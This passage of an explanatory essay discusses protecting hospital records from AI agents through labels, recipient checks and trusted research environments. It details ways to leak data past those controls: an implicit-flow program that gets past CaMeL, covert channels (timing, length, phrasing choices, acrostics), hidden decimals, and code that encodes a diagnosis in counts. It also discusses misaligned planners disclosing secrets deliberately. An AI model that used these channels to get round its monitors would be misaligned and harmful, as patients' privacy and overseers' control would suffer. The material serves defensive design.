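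For the billing agent, the approval workload depends largely on how narrowly the hospital draws the labels. Approving all 1,000 of its daily replies at five minutes each would take 83 hours. If replies based on a patient's own invoices can go to her without approval, only the few that involve restricted notes need it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes another line of research, "controlled continuation", which involves finding a permitted way to finish a task after the rules block the first attempt.

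### Leaks that labels miss

Labels would have helped with Tom Hale. Only the billing office may read the invoice row about alcohol withdrawal, so if the agent mentions the alcohol problem in a ticket, the ticket inherits that limit, even if the software can't identify the comment as a diagnosis. But combining labels doesn't protect a secret that can be inferred from public facts. Anyone who may read the travel claim, visitor list and job advertisement that together reveal a secret government contract may also read what the agent concludes from them. Checking messages one at a time has a similar gap because, as *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes, such checks don't account for what the recipient already knows.

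An agent can also reveal a secret through what it does instead of what it writes. Garby and colleagues found a way to do this in CaMeL, even with its policies switched on. Their example uses a bank balance, but a program about psychiatric notes would work the same way:

1. Set A and B to "yes".
2. If the patient has restricted notes, set A to "no".
3. If A is still "yes", set B to "no".
4. If B is "yes", send an email.

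For a patient with notes, the second step changes A, and CaMeL labels A as secret. The third step then does nothing, so B keeps its value and public label, and the email goes out. For a patient without notes, B becomes "no" and no email is sent. Anyone waiting for the email learns whether the patient has notes, even if the email is blank. CaMeL misses this leak because it relabels a value only when the program changes it, and B doesn't change when the patient has notes.

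FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, deliberately does not prevent leaks of this kind. It guarantees that secret data doesn't flow directly into a message, but an observer could still learn something from the order of the agent's tool calls. Preventing that would mean banning nearly all outgoing messages after the agent has read anything secret. FIDES also doesn't cover leaks through timing or message length.

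*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists four hidden channels for leaking data: when an agent sends a message, how long the message is, whether the agent sends anything at all, and which of several acceptable wordings it picks. An agent that can choose among eight harmless phrasings can convey three bits per email, since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. Identifying one of 70,000 diagnosis codes takes 17 bits, so six emails are enough if the recipient knows what each phrasing stands for.

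The proposal is to send messages in fixed time windows, pad them to fixed lengths and restrict them to templates. These limits reduce how much data an agent can leak through its messages, but they don't stop leaks entirely. The billing agent could do most of its work under them. It could choose between "refund" and "no refund" while an ordinary program writes a rather stiff letter from the invoice, so the agent's choice could leak at most one bit per complaint.

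### Does the model have to be honest?

In a hijacked agent, the planning model is still trying to do what the user asked, and the danger comes from text it reads, so keeping that text away from the planner works. This does not protect against a misaligned planner, which can write a harmful plan before the agent reads any outside text. CaMeL's separation of planning from data and FIDES's check on trust both assume that the planner's own decisions are sound. Costa and colleagues state that they treat the model as trusted.

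The check on recipients doesn't need that assumption. Ordinary code compares the email's recipients with the draft's permitted readers, and the result is the same whether or not the planner is misaligned. But the hospital has to run this check on every message. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser policy, which allows an otherwise forbidden disclosure if no untrusted text influenced it, on the grounds that it was then presumably intentional. A misaligned planner might well make such a disclosure intentionally, and the policy would allow it.

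Garby and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee of this kind. They built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used a proof checker to prove that secrets can't influence what an outside observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers the actual code that runs the agent. Even a fully compromised model can't get past the policy, provided the developer labels the sources correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool.

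The one exception is that the model may declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Some tasks require this, but a misaligned model could do it freely. The proof shows that this loosens only the limits on untrusted data, not those on secrets. In 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file that the user had told the agent to read and use to make a payment.

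RTBAS and FLOWSEAL are harder to classify. RTBAS withholds restricted text from the model whenever the label for the next step doesn't cover it, so a dishonest model can't leak that text at that step. But RTBAS lets a user approve a blocked call, and a misaligned agent could make a bad call look reasonable. Shim and colleagues assume an agent that wouldn't leak on purpose. FLOWSEAL's program intercepts every message whatever the agent intends, but a model still has to notice that the text comes from a protected record, and the researchers say that paraphrases sometimes get past it. An agent that wanted to reveal Reed's diagnosis could spell it out in the first letters of a message about parking.

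All of these guarantees also depend on checking every route by which data can leave. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that tracking where data came from doesn't by itself guard every route, so a hospital that labels its records perfectly but forgets to check the ticketing tool can still leak records through it.

### Leaving the data where it is

For many questions, a hospital can keep its records in place, run the agent's code on them, and return only the results, so the agent never receives records it could leak. Health researchers already work this way in trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved people analyze records and all output is checked before it leaves.

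OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs for general practice records in England, is stricter than many secure research environments because researchers can't look at individual records. They write their code against made-up data with the same structure as the real data. The platform then runs the code inside the data centers of the companies that hold the records, and keeps a public log of what it ran. Researchers can view the resulting tables within the secure system, but have to request the release of anything they want to take out.

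Two trained checkers review each request. Researchers are expected to remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest. The checkers also look for figures that describe one person without appearing to, such as the highest age in a group or a single dot on a graph, and for tables that reveal more when compared. If one table shows 212 diabetic patients aged 40 to 79 and another shows 208 aged 40 to 78, then four are 79. Rounding both figures to the nearest five gives 210, which hides the difference.

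This takes a lot of skilled time. Suppose two checkers each spend half an hour on a request. A research team that makes three requests a week needs three hours of checking a week. An agent that made 200 requests a day would need 200 hours a day, a full day's work for 25 people. Software can do some of the checking. SACRO, a British project, developed a tool that tests tables for small groups and for totals dominated by one member, and leaves doubtful cases to a person. The tool can't easily detect whether a new table reveals something when combined with one that another team published last year, and people often miss that too.

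Checkers may also overlook data hidden on purpose. A researcher could store a patient's diagnosis in the last decimal places of an average, and the table would look normal. Trusted research environments accept this risk partly because they know their researchers, who have been trained, have signed agreements and stand to lose their access and reputation. An agent has no such stake, so a hospital that copied the system for its agents would lack one of the system's main safeguards.

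The billing agent could use this method to find out whether patients are often charged twice. It would write a program against invented invoices, the hospital would run it on the real ones, and the agent would get back rounded counts by department. It would never see Hale's row or the free text in the "remarks" column, where an outsider might have planted an instruction. The hospital would have to withhold error messages, because a program that fails on an unexpected entry often prints that entry in the message. To handle a complaint from one patient, the agent would still need to read her actual invoice, so the hospital would still need the labels and the check on recipients.

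The agent's code needs checking as well as its results. A program could report 40 double charges in radiology if Hale had treatment for alcohol withdrawal and 60 if he didn't. Both counts are well above the minimum, so a checker who saw only the table would release either one. A person reading the code might notice the trick, but not reliably if the agent wrote 2,000 lines. It would be safer to let the agent choose from a short list of counting functions that the hospital wrote itself, with fixed groups and no way to name a patient.
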